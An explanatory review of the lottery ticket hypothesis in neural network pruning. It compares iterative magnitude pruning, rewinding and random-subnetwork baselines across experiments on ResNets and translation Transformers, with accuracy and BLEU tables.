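# Winning lottery tickets in ResNets and Transformers, and when random subnetworks do as well

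## The 2018 hypothesis and the comparisons that test it

The lottery ticket hypothesis is the claim that a large neural network contains, before any training, a much smaller network that can train alone to the same accuracy. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, supported it with experiments on small image classifiers. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for such networks in two larger models, a ResNet image classifier and a Transformer for translation, and did not find them. Other groups then changed the search procedure and reported success in both. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups compared their small networks with different baselines and required different levels of performance to count as a success.

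### Weights, masks and pruning

A neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights, called the initialization, and changes them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), called "stochastic" because the examples come in random order.

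Pruning means removing weights from a network. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight, where a one keeps the weight and a zero fixes it at zero. The network that remains is a subnetwork. Its sparsity is the share of weights removed and its density is the share kept, so 90% sparsity is 10% density. Usage varies, and Frankle and Carbin use "sparsity" for the share that remains. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole units, such as the channels of an image network or entire layers. The hypothesis grew out of unstructured pruning.

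Magnitude pruning, a widely used rule for choosing the mask, removes the weights with the smallest absolute values, on the assumption that they contribute least. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han et al., 2015) alternated pruning with further training and cut AlexNet, an image classifier, to a ninth of its weights without losing accuracy. Pruning in a single step had cut it only to a fifth.

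Yet the accuracy of these small networks seemed to depend on training the large network first. When researchers gave the same sparse network new random weights and trained it from scratch, it usually ended up less accurate, because ordinary training did not reach the good weights that existed for it.

### The hypothesis

Frankle and Carbin proposed that the fresh random weights were the problem, and that the sparse network could train from the start if its weights were set to the values they had in the large network before training.

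More exactly, let θ₀ be the initial weights of the full network. Suppose that training the full network brings the error on held-out validation examples to its minimum at iteration j, with test accuracy a. For a mask m, write m ⊙ θ₀ for the initial weights with the masked ones set to zero. The hypothesis is that some mask m exists for which three things hold when the subnetwork trains from m ⊙ θ₀:

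- it reaches its own minimum at iteration j′ ≤ j
- its test accuracy there is a′ ≥ a
- m keeps far fewer weights than the full network has

Frankle and Carbin named such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because its connections happened to draw good starting values.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because it claims only that winning tickets exist, and a failed search may only mean that the search was bad. An experiment can show whether a given procedure finds tickets in a given network, and nearly all the evidence is of this kind. Frankle and Carbin also offered a bolder conjecture, which they said was untested, that SGD on a large network in effect selects and trains a well-initialized subnetwork. According to this conjecture, large networks train easily because they contain more candidate subnetworks.

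The wording of the hypothesis has drifted since 2018. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says in its abstract that winning tickets can achieve "even better performance" than the full network, but a few pages later says they reach similar accuracy. The survey also covers strong tickets, which are subnetworks of an untrained network that perform well without any training of their weights. Several of the field's existence proofs concern strong tickets, so they do not settle whether a sparse network can train well.

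### ResNets, Transformers and BLEU

The residual network, or ResNet, addressed the problem that adding layers to a network could make it less accurate. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and got a higher error with 34 layers than with 18 (28.5% against 27.9%). The deeper network also had a higher error on its training data. They added shortcut connections, so that a block of two or three layers outputs F(x) + x, where x is the block's input and F(x) is a learned correction. With shortcuts, the 34-layer error fell to 25.0%. ResNet-50 is the 50-layer version for ImageNet. ResNet-20 is a much smaller version, with about 270,000 weights, for CIFAR-10, a dataset with 50,000 small training images in ten classes.

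*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for translation. An encoder turns the source sentence into a list of vectors, and a decoder produces the translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Both are stacks of six layers. Their main operation is attention, in which each position takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. The match between a position's query (a row of Q) and the other positions' keys (rows of K) sets the share of each value (a row of V) in the average. The network recomputes these shares for every sentence. The weights that pruning can remove are in the matrices that produce Q, K and V, in the feed-forward layers that follow, and in the embeddings that turn tokens into vectors. The Transformer has no convolutions, but it has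 a ResNet-style shortcut around every attention and feed-forward step.

Translation has no simple accuracy figure, so researchers use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation. *TensorBLEU* (2025) restates the formula as BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ). The term pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, capped so that repeating a common word doesn't raise the score, and n typically runs from 1 to 4. When the weights wₙ are equal, the exponential is the geometric mean of the four shares. BP is a penalty for output shorter than the reference. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. Vaswani and colleagues, for example, reported 27.3 for their base model and 28.4 for a larger one on the English-German task of WMT 2014, a shared translation benchmark.

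BLEU scores from different papers are hard to compare. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's output using several common ways of splitting the reference text into words, and the score changed by as much as 1.8 points for one language pair and by 0.8 for English to German. The WMT 2014 English-German test set also exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. A half-point gap between two papers may therefore come only from differences in text processing, though the same gap within one paper may be meaningful.

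### Iterative magnitude pruning

The procedure behind most lottery ticket results is iterative magnitude pruning, or IMP:

1. Draw random initial weights θ₀ and keep a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that have the smallest absolute values.
4. Set every other remaining weight back to its value in θ₀.
5. Go back to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop at the desired sparsity.

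IMP uses training only to choose the mask and then discards the trained weights, which ordinary compression still tends to keep. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026), for instance, starts each round of training from the weights left by the previous round. Frankle and Carbin also tried keeping the trained weights between rounds and resetting to θ₀ only once, at the end. Resetting in every round preserved accuracy down to smaller network sizes on all four networks where they compared the two methods.

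Each round keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so n rounds leave 0.8ⁿ of the original weights. This explains the odd-looking percentages in this literature: five rounds leave 32.8%, eight leave 16.8% and eleven leave 8.6%. Each round requires a full training run. Frankle and Carbin needed 15 or more consecutive runs to find one ticket, and gave that as their reason for not attempting ImageNet.

One-shot pruning takes less compute than pruning over several rounds. It trains the network once, removes all the unwanted weights in one step, and resets the rest. But magnitude is only a rough guide to a weight's importance, so a single large cut may remove weights that a series of small cuts would have kept.

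Another variation changes step 4 by resetting the weights to their values at some iteration k early in training, instead of to θ₀. This is called rewinding (or "late resetting"), and it matters a great deal in larger networks. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) treat the 2018 method as the special case k = 0. They call a rewound subnetwork "matching" if it reaches full accuracy, because its starting weights are no longer random and so it has not won a lottery at initialization. Other authors still use "winning ticket" for both.

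Gradual magnitude pruning never resets the weights to earlier values. *To prune, or not to prune* (2017), by Michael Zhu and Suyog Gupta, introduced a version that raises the sparsity in small steps during one training run, each time masking the smallest weights in a layer. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), on sparse language models, uses a cubic schedule that it traces to Zhu and Gupta. With a target of 90% sparsity, such a schedule removes about 79% of the weights by halfway through the pruning period, leaving the second half for the delicate last cuts. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) uses a linear schedule instead, which would have removed 45% by then. Both schedules produce a trained sparse network rather than a ticket, but such networks serve as one baseline for judging tickets.

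### The evidence of 2018

Frankle and Carbin began with Lenet-300-100, a fully connected network of about 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In each round they pruned 20% of the remaining weights in every layer except the output layer, where they pruned 10%, so their densities are slightly above the powers of 0.8. For each ticket they also trained a control, called random reinitialization, that kept the mask but drew new starting weights from the original distribution. Their argument depends on this control because it changes only the starting values.

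The reinitialized subnetworks fell below the full network's accuracy after seven rounds of pruning, when 21.1% of the weights remained. The tickets with their original weights lasted nine more rounds, until 2.9% remained. At 21% density, a ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than the same subnetwork reinitialized. It was also half a percentage point more accurate, a fair amount on a task where the full network already gets about 98%. One-shot pruning found winning tickets here too, with accuracy above the full network's down to about 5% density, though IMP did better at small sizes.

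Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in a winning ticket moved further during training than the other weights did, which is evidence against the idea that tickets succeed because they start close to where training ends. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, magnitude pruning favours weights that grew. They also drew new starting weights from the ticket's own pool of initial values. This did little better than ordinary reinitialization, so the overall distribution of values does not explain the tickets' success. The exact values do not explain it either, since adding random noise half as large as the spread of a layer's initial weights barely changed the tickets' accuracy. Even with noise three times as large as that spread, the tickets still beat the reinitialized networks.

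Three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern, with accuracy gains of up to 3.5 points over the full network. On two deeper networks, IMP found no winning tickets when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was the usual 0.1. These were VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, and ResNet-20, which Frankle and Carbin mislabelled "Resnet-18". At 0.01, IMP did find winning tickets in the ResNet, but they reached at most 89.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the full network trained at 0.1.

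Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training, fixed most of this. With warmup, VGG-19 yielded winning tickets at a learning rate of 0.1 with as few as 1.5% of its weights remaining. ResNet-20 reached the full 90.5% accuracy with a quarter of its weights, but at a rate of 0.03, and none of the settings tested produced winning tickets at 0.1. So the original paper already included a ResNet on which the method failed under standard training, and the learning rate later became a subject of dispute.

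### What "random" means

A subnetwork has a mask and a set of starting weights, and an experimenter can randomize either or both.

| Subnetwork | Mask | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | learned by pruning | original or rewound |
| Random reinitialization | learned by pruning | new random draw |
| Random mask | drawn by chance | original or rewound |
| Both random | drawn by chance | new random draw |

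Papers call all of the last three "random", but they test different things. A ticket that beats the same mask with reinitialized weights shows that the starting weights matter, given the mask. A ticket that beats a random mask shows that it matters which weights one keeps. Randomizing both at once tests whether the search as a whole helps, but doesn't show whether the gain came from the mask or the starting weights.

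Without rewinding, the last two rows are almost the same experiment. The initial weights within a layer are independent draws from one distribution, so a random subset of them is statistically no different from a new draw. If the weights are rewound to a later iteration instead, the random mask keeps weights that have already had some training, so the two experiments differ.

Frankle and colleagues ran two of these controls on the MNIST network at 3.5% density. The full network scored 98.3% and the IMP subnetwork 98.2%. The learned mask with new weights scored 97.5%, and a random mask scored 96.7%. The mask and the starting weights each account for about half of the ticket's advantage. The split was different in the 2018 experiments on convolutional networks, where Frankle and Carbin saw no significant difference between reinitialized tickets and randomly sparse networks. They guessed that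 MNIST is special because only parts of each image carry information, so a learned mask on a fully connected network can select those parts.

Random masks also differ in what they preserve from the learned mask. In *One ticket to win them all*, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019) gave subnetworks new weights and compared three masks on CIFAR-10: the learned mask, the learned mask shuffled within each layer, and the learned mask shuffled across the whole network. Shuffling within layers reduced accuracy somewhat. Shuffling across the whole network reduced it far more, because it also destroyed the information about how many weights each layer should keep. Morcos and colleagues chose the full shuffle with new weights as their control, arguing that anyone training a sparse network from scratch would not have a learned mask to borrow from. This control is reasonable, but it is also the easiest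 of these baselines to beat.

Gale and colleagues use "random" in another sense. Their "random pruning" gradually removes randomly chosen weights during a single training run, and the remaining weights keep their trained values. It is a minimum baseline for pruning methods, not a random ticket, because the weights are never reset to an early state.

### What counts as success

Morcos and colleagues set the weakest standard, requiring a good ticket to "significantly" outperform random tickets. Frankle and Carbin require a ticket to match the full network. A subnetwork can meet the first standard but not the second. At the low learning rate, VGG-19 subnetworks stayed within one percentage point of the full network's accuracy down to 3.5% density and clearly outperformed their reinitialized versions, but Frankle and Carbin did not call them winning tickets because they fell short of the full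 network.

Matching the full network can be too easy a test, for two reasons. A low learning rate can reduce the full network's accuracy as well as the ticket's, as it did for ResNet-20. And at mild sparsity, even subnetworks with random masks or new random weights can match. Zhuang Liu and co-authors reported in 2018 that VGG-19 still reached full accuracy with up to 80% of its weights pruned and the rest reinitialized at random. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but they also found winning tickets at up to 98.5% sparsity, where reinitialized networks did much worse. Frankle and colleagues therefore count only nontrivial sparsities, those at which subnetworks with random masks no longer match. This threshold varies widely between networks: random masks still matched with 17% of the weights left in VGG-16, but stopped matching with about 80% left in ResNet-20. Matching with 25% of the weights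 left is therefore good evidence for the hypothesis in ResNet-20 but no evidence for it in VGG-16.

Gale and colleagues pruned a network with gradual magnitude pruning, kept the final mask, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and retrained to see whether the result was as good as the pruned network. Following Liu's group, they did the same with new random weights, and in some of those runs they trained for up to twice as many steps. Their interest was practical, because if a learned mask were enough, one could save it, share it, and do all later training on the small network.

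At moderate sparsity this test nearly requires full accuracy, because a network pruned during training loses little. At high sparsity the pruned network is less accurate than the full one, so a ticket could pass without being a winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense. A ticket that fails could still be far more accurate than any subnetwork with a random mask.

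## 2018 to early 2019: The effect fails to appear in ResNet-50 and a translation Transformer

In October 2018, seven months after Frankle and Carbin's paper first appeared, Liu, Sun and colleagues reported results in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* suggesting that a ticket's starting weights didn't matter. They gave pruned networks new random weights, trained them, and often matched the accuracy of ordinary pruning. The clearest exception was ResNet-50 on ImageNet with individual weights removed. Four months later, Gale and colleagues tested both new and original weights on that network and on a translation Transformer, at much higher sparsities, and found that neither worked.

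### Pruned networks with new random weights

In ordinary pruning, researchers train a large network, prune it, and then fine-tune it by training the surviving weights a little longer from their trained values. Most assumed that those values were worth keeping. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption by also training each pruned network from new random weights.

The outcome of such a test depends on how long the new network trains. A pruned network needs less computation per epoch (one pass through the training data), so training it for as many epochs as the large network uses less computation in total. Liu and colleagues therefore tested both Scratch-E, which matches the large network's number of epochs, and Scratch-B, which matches its total computation. On ImageNet, they limited Scratch-B to twice the large network's epochs.

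They did this for six structured pruning methods and one unstructured method, the magnitude pruning of Han's group. These are some of their ImageNet accuracies for ResNets, in percent:

| What the pruning removed | Full network | Pruned, trained weights kept | Scratch-E | Scratch-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels of ResNet-34 | 73.31 | 72.29 | 72.55 | 72.91 |
| Whole blocks of ResNet-50, leaving 26 layers | 76.12 | 71.82 | 72.55 | 73.41 |
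| 30% of ResNet-50's convolution weights | 76.15 | 76.06 | 74.77 | 75.70 |
| 60% of ResNet-50's convolution weights | 76.15 | 76.09 | 73.69 | 74.91 |

With structured pruning, Scratch-B equalled or beat the pruned network in nearly every comparison. In four of the six structured methods, a person decides in advance how many channels each layer keeps. Once the weights are reinitialized, the choice of channels doesn't matter, because the channels of an untrained layer are interchangeable. The pruned network is then just a narrower ResNet, and narrow ResNets train well, which helps explain the result. It therefore has little bearing on lottery tickets, whose masks remove individual weights throughout a layer.

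The results for unstructured pruning, the relevant case here, were mixed. On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 with 95% of its convolution weights removed reached 93.63% accuracy when trained from new weights under Scratch-B and 93.34% after fine-tuning. A 110-layer ResNet at the same sparsity reached 91.55% from new weights and 92.35% after fine-tuning. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained from new weights was less accurate than the fine-tuned network with only 30% of the weights removed, and more than a percentage point less accurate with 60% removed. Liu and colleagues suggested that very sparse networks may be hard to train directly, that ImageNet may be too large or complex, or that unstructured pruning may change the distribution of the weights more than structured pruning does.

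Later papers question even the structured result. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* used short fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate of the original training, and found no noticeable gain from longer fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. But in *Dynamical Isometry* (2021), a pruned ResNet-34 fine-tuned for 90 epochs with a decaying learning rate beat the one trained from scratch. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) also found in its own comparison that fine-tuning generally did better than training from scratch, most clearly on ImageNet. The trained values seem to be more useful than Liu and colleagues thought.

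Liu and colleagues also compared learned masks with random ones, which removed individual weights with the same probability everywhere in the network. They trained both kinds of pruned network from new random weights. On VGG networks the learned mask was far more efficient, but on a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 it was not significantly better than the random one. They attributed the difference to where pruning had removed weights. It had removed very unequal shares from different parts of VGG but nearly equal shares throughout the ResNet, so a uniformly random mask already left about the right number of weights in each part of the ResNet. The experiment did not test winning tickets, because neither pruned network kept its original initial weights.

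### Tickets at a large learning rate

Liu and colleagues tested the lottery ticket hypothesis directly by keeping the learned mask and comparing the original initial weights with new ones. They pruned VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, both in one shot and iteratively, and trained at two initial learning rates. The higher rate, 0.1, was standard for these networks. Frankle and Carbin had mostly used much lower rates, with a different optimizer, Adam.

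The one-shot results for ResNet-50, in percent and averaged over five runs, were:

| Sparsity | Rate 0.1, original weights | Rate 0.1, new weights | Rate 0.01, original weights | Rate 0.01, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full network) | 93.48 | n/a | 91.06 | n/a |
| 40% | 92.94 | 93.06 | 91.16 | 90.92 |
| 60% | 92.56 | 92.69 | 91.00 | 90.43 |
| 80% | 91.83 | 91.69 | 90.92 | 89.71 |
| 95% | 88.75 | 88.59 | 87.76 | 87.20 |

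The lottery ticket effect appears at the low learning rate, 0.01. With 80% of the weights removed, the ticket comes within 0.14 points of the full network's accuracy and beats the reinitialized version by 1.2 points. At the high rate, 0.1, the ticket loses this advantage, and both versions fall well behind the full network. The low rate also gives lower accuracy. At 80% sparsity, a network with new random weights trained at the high rate beats the ticket trained at the low rate. On this evidence, the original weights helped only at the less accurate learning rate.

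Liu and colleagues guessed that a small learning rate keeps the trained weights close to their initial values, so the initialization still matters at the end of training. They acknowledged that Frankle and Carbin had also reported failures on deeper networks at the large learning rate. Frankle and Carbin had addressed these failures with warmup, but Liu and colleagues ran both rates with a schedule that only steps down.

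The VGG-16 half of the experiment is less informative because, at the high learning rate, both the original and the new weights reached the full network's accuracy with up to 80% of the weights removed. Over that range, the test could not have shown an advantage for either. With structured pruning, the original weights made no difference at either learning rate, as one would expect if the pruned network is just a narrower one.

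### How Gale, Elsen and Hooker set up their test

By early 2019, Frankle and Carbin held that a sparse network needs its original weights in order to train, while Liu's group held that new random weights are enough. Gale and colleagues, at Google Brain and DeepMind, pointed out that nearly all the evidence for both views came from small image datasets. Liu's group had tried unstructured pruning on ImageNet, but only at 30% and 60% sparsity. Their own paper, *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (February 2019), mainly compares pruning methods and reports results from more than 4,000 experiments. Its last part tests lottery tickets and new random weights.

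The image network was ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet for 128,000 steps of 1,024 images, or about 100 epochs. The unpruned network reached 76.69% accuracy, averaged over three runs. The standard recipe already included a short warmup, in which the learning rate rose to 0.4 over the first five epochs. The rate later fell by a factor of ten at epochs 30, 60 and 80. The translation network was the base Transformer, trained on WMT 2014 English-German with Adam for 500,000 steps. Unpruned, it scored 27.29 BLEU, averaged over five runs. More than 99.7% of the weights in each model were eligible for pruning, including the Transformer's embeddings, and sparsities ranged from 50% to 98%.

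The masks came from gradual magnitude pruning, the method of *To prune, or not to prune*. Starting at step t₀, it prunes n times at intervals of Δt steps, and the sparsity at step t is

s(t) = s_f + (s_i − s_f)(1 − (t − t₀)/(nΔt))³

where s_i is the sparsity at the start, usually zero, and s_f is the target. In the version that Gale and colleagues used, a removed weight can return later in the run if training makes it large enough. At each sparsity they searched for the best settings, which for ResNet-50 meant 54 combinations of starting point, end point, pruning interval and label smoothing (a regularization method that softens the training labels).

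Each layer lost the same share of its weights, which left small layers with very few. At 98% sparsity, the first layer of ResNet-50 kept 188 weights, fewer than three for each output channel, and only one combination of settings trained without numerical failure. Gale and colleagues knew that equal shares were not ideal. When they left the first layer unpruned, pruned the last one less and trained for 50% longer, accuracy at 95% sparsity rose from 70.59% to 72.71%. Later researchers revisited how to divide weights among layers.

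Gale and colleagues tested each mask under five conditions. The lottery ticket condition used the original initial weights and the normal number of steps. Two more were Liu's Scratch-E and Scratch-B, with Scratch-B running for up to twice as many steps. The last two repeated Scratch-E and Scratch-B with the spread of the initial weights adjusted for the number of remaining connections, because a unit with fewer inputs otherwise receives a weaker signal. No condition used a random mask.

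Gale and colleagues repeated their experiments unusually many times for networks of this size. For the Transformer, they repeated the best pruning run five times at each sparsity to get five masks, then trained each mask five times under every condition. For ResNet-50, they used three masks and trained each three times. Each averaged point therefore covers 25 Transformer runs or nine ResNet-50 runs, so an unlucky seed probably doesn't explain the result.

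This procedure prunes in small steps within one training run and resets the weights to their initial values only once, at the end. Iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) resets them after every round, so each further cut depends on how the sparse network trains from its own initial weights, whereas in gradual pruning it depends on weights that have been training all along. Frankle and Carbin had already found that resetting every round preserved accuracy at smaller network sizes than resetting once. But gradual pruning takes far less compute. At 20% per round, IMP needs 18 full training runs to reach 98% sparsity. One pruned ResNet-50 run took Gale and colleagues 12.5 hours on eight accelerators, so finding a single ticket at that sparsity with IMP would have taken more than nine days.

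### No sparse network caught up

None of the five conditions matched the network pruned during training, in either model, at any sparsity tested, and the gap grew as sparsity rose. Doubling the number of training steps helped the networks with new weights, but not enough to close the gap. Adjusting the spread of the initial weights did not help. Gale and colleagues also tried four learning rate schedules for the longer ResNet-50 runs. Doubling the length of every phase worked best by a wide margin, but the network still fell short.

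Gale and colleagues plot these results as curves and do not state the size of the gap in the text. The target is known exactly because they released the best pruned networks and their scores. The table also includes their random pruning baseline, which removes randomly chosen weights during training.

| Sparsity | ResNet-50, magnitude pruning (%) | ResNet-50, random pruning (%) | Transformer, magnitude pruning (BLEU) | Transformer, random pruning (BLEU) |
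|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.53 | 74.59 | 26.33 | 24.56 |
| 70% | 76.38 | 72.20 | 25.21 | 24.01 |
| 80% | 75.58 | 70.21 | 24.65 | 23.15 |
| 90% | 73.91 | 65.00 | 23.26 | 20.67 |
| 95% | 70.59 | 58.04 | 20.75 | 17.42 |
| 98% | 57.90 | 43.99 | 16.37 | 10.94 |

At every sparsity, the pruned networks score below the full networks, which reach 76.69% accuracy for ResNet-50 and 27.29 BLEU for the Transformer. At 50% sparsity, the difference is tiny for ResNet-50 but almost a full BLEU point for the Transformer. Any sparse network that scores below the pruned networks therefore also scores below the full ones, so the tickets failed by Frankle and Carbin's standard as well as by the one that Gale and colleagues set.

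The comparison favours pruning during training in one respect. Gale and colleagues chose the best pruned networks from a large search over settings, but the only search they report for the networks trained from a fixed mask covered four schedules. A similar search for these networks might have narrowed the gap, but it seems less likely to have closed it, since the gap appeared in both models and widened steadily with sparsity.

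The study's results with new random weights confirm what Liu's group had found for ResNet-50 and extend it to far higher sparsities and to a Transformer. Gale and colleagues concluded that the earlier successes with unstructured pruning probably came from low sparsity and small or medium-sized tasks. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues later found a possible reason why such networks train badly. Sparse networks have poor gradient flow at initialization, meaning that the error signal used to adjust the weights is too weak at the start. They recommend initial weights that take the sparsity into account, although the adjusted weights in Gale's experiments brought no benefit, and neither had those tried by Liu's group.

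### Was it the scale?

Gale and colleagues thought the tickets probably failed mainly because of scale, since they used harder tasks and larger models than Frankle and Carbin had. This is plausible, but their experiments do not isolate the effect of scale. They also used a different pruning procedure, and they did not report testing it on a small network where IMP was known to find tickets.

Scale may not fully explain the failures, because the effect can disappear without a large dataset or a large network. The search had already failed on CIFAR-10 at the usual learning rate, both in Frankle and Carbin's small ResNet-20 and in the ResNet-50 of Liu's group. Like Gale's ResNet-50, these networks used a high learning rate and had their weights reset all the way to initialization. The translation Transformer is harder to fit into this pattern because it trained with Adam and its own learning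 rate schedule.

In their conclusion, Gale and colleagues call their results "strong counterexamples" to the theories of both earlier groups. The results are strong evidence against the claim that one can generally train a network from scratch with a pruned network's mask and reach the same performance. They do not refute the hypothesis itself, which is only that some suitable mask exists.

Gale and colleagues also wrote that they could not try every setting and that other architectures might behave differently. They limited their negative result to unstructured pruning and regarded Liu's evidence on removing whole units as strong. They found the same failure in a convolutional image network and an attention-based translation network, which gives no sign that one architecture contains tickets and the other does not. However, a search procedure that failed for both could have hidden such a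 difference.

### How later papers described the result

The first citations described Gale's experiment fairly accurately. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, March 2019) said that on deeper networks the original procedure finds subnetworks that perform no better than when randomly reinitialized, and that Gale's group had found this for ResNet-50 too. It correctly applies "random" to the weights, but it shifts the emphasis, because the text of Gale's paper compares each condition with the network pruned during training and does not directly compare original weights with new ones.

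*Playing the Lottery with Rewards and Multiple Languages* (Yu, Edunov and colleagues, June 2019) gave a summary that is easier to misread. It stated that Gale's group had found, for both ResNets and Transformers, that random subnetworks "could achieve similar performance to that of winning ticket networks". If a random subnetwork here means a learned mask with new weights, the sentence means much the same as Frankle's. But many readers will picture a subnetwork chosen at random, which is an experiment that Gale and colleagues did not do. The wording also implies that the search had found winning tickets, when the original result was that it had found none.

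Three of the four people who wrote this summary also wrote *One ticket to win them all*, which appeared the same month and gives a more accurate account. In it, Morcos and colleagues say that Gale's group was "unable to find successful winning tickets", and that earlier studies, including Gale's, kept the learned mask for their random tickets and randomized only the weights. Both papers object that Gale's group used neither iterative pruning nor rewinding. Yu and colleagues call the procedure one-shot, but only the reset happened once, and the mask developed over many small cuts.

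Gale's study included random pruning as a baseline, choosing which weights to keep by chance, and it did clearly worse than magnitude pruning. At 90% sparsity, it trailed by almost nine points on ResNet-50 and by 2.6 BLEU on the Transformer. Gale and colleagues also tested two more elaborate methods. Variational dropout learns a noise level for each weight and removes the noisiest, and l₀ regularization penalizes the number of weights in use. Variational dropout beat random pruning in both models. The l₀ method produced no usable sparse ResNet-50, and among the released Transformers it did worse than random pruning only at 90% sparsity (20.05 BLEU against 20.67).

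Gale and colleagues found random pruning "surprisingly reasonable" on the Transformer, where at 70% sparsity it was only 1.2 BLEU behind magnitude pruning. Even together with the failure of the tickets, this doesn't show that random subnetworks do as well as winning ones, because the randomly pruned networks kept their trained weights, while the tickets had to start training over at full sparsity.

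*Data Level Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Vision Transformers* (2022) also misdescribes Gale's study, listing it among those showing that trainable subnetworks of Transformers exist early in training instead of at initialization. Gale and colleagues had no evidence about subnetworks early in training, because they reset every ticket to step zero. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020), Chen, Frankle and colleagues cite the study more carefully, only for the absence of such subnetworks at initialization, though a failed search with one kind of mask doesn't establish even that. *Rare Gems: Finding Lottery Tickets at Initialization* gives the closest paraphrase, that networks trained from initialization cannot compete with networks pruned during training.

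## 2019 to 2020: Rewinding separates winning from random subnetworks in ResNets

In March 2019, soon after Gale's study appeared, Frankle and Carbin's group began resetting the surviving weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, rather than to their initial values. With this change, the group found sparse subnetworks of ResNet-50 that trained to full accuracy on ImageNet. Randomly masked subnetworks with the same early weights did not reach full accuracy.

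### Moving the reset point

The idea for rewinding came from warmup, which had made it possible to find winning tickets in deeper networks in 2018. Warmup lowers the learning rate only at the start of training, so a high rate later evidently does little harm. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (the later title of *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis at Scale*), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) suspected that sparse networks are especially sensitive to noise in the first steps. If so, the full network could train through this period before the sparse network takes over.

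Their procedure first trains the full network for k steps and saves a copy of the weights, θₖ. Iterative magnitude pruning then runs as before, except that each round resets the surviving weights to their values in θₖ and trains them from step k to the final step, T. The subnetwork trains for only T − k steps after the reset, so rewinding does not give it extra training. The group restated the hypothesis to say that, for some k much smaller than T, there is a mask m that keeps few weights and for which m ⊙ θₖ can be trained to the full network's accuracy in at most T − k steps.

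The March 2019 experiments on ResNet-50 varied both the reset point and the number of pruning rounds, which makes it possible to separate their effects:

| | Weights reset to step 0 | Weights rewound to an early epoch |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot pruning | loses accuracy at any sparsity | full accuracy up to 70% sparsity |
| Iterative pruning, 20% per round | loses accuracy at any sparsity | full accuracy up to 80% sparsity |

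Iteratively pruned subnetworks that weren't rewound did as badly with their original weights as with new random ones. Rewinding alone was enough to find winning subnetworks at up to 70% sparsity, and adding iterative pruning raised the limit to 80%. Morcos's and Yu's groups had objected that Gale's study used neither rewinding nor iterative pruning, and for ResNet-50 the lack of rewinding seems to have mattered far more.

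The ResNet's shortcut connections don't explain the effect, which also appears in Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier without ResNet-style shortcuts. With one-shot pruning, ResNet-50 reached full accuracy when rewound to epoch 4 of 90. Inception-v3 did so at 70% sparsity when rewound to epoch 6 of 171, and SqueezeNet, a much smaller classifier, did so at 50% sparsity when rewound to epoch 10 of 150.

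The one-shot experiment resembles Gale's in resetting the weights once, after choosing the mask, but the masks differed because Gale's group pruned gradually and removed the same share of weights from every layer. Evci's group later addressed part of this difference by applying masks from gradual pruning to rewound weights. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) report in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that the retrained network ended up so close to the pruned one that the error did not rise along a straight line between them. A mask from gradual pruning can therefore guide a rewound network back to the pruned solution, which is further reason to attribute Gale's ResNet-50 result to the reset to step 0.

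### Tickets against random subnetworks at step 0

Frankle's group also ran the comparison with random masks that Gale's study lacked. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, published in December 2019, Frankle and colleagues gave the accuracy of each kind of subnetwork when its weights start from step 0. The scores are percentages, averaged over three initializations, with standard deviations below 0.2:

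| Network | Weights kept | Full network | IMP | Random mask | Learned mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 16.8% | 91.7 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| ResNet-20 with warmup | 8.6% | 89.7 | 89.6 | 85.7 | 85.6 |
| VGG-16 | 1.5% | 93.7 | 90.9 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| VGG-16 with warmup | 1.5% | 93.4 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 30% | 76.1 | 73.7 | 73.1 | 73.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 30% | 78.1 | 75.7 | 75.2 | 75.5 |

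The group pruned the two ImageNet networks in one shot to save compute, and pruned the others iteratively. For each network, it chose the highest sparsity at which the IMP subnetwork matched the full network from some rewinding point. This choice gives the clearest contrast with random subnetworks, but it limits the table to one sparsity per network.

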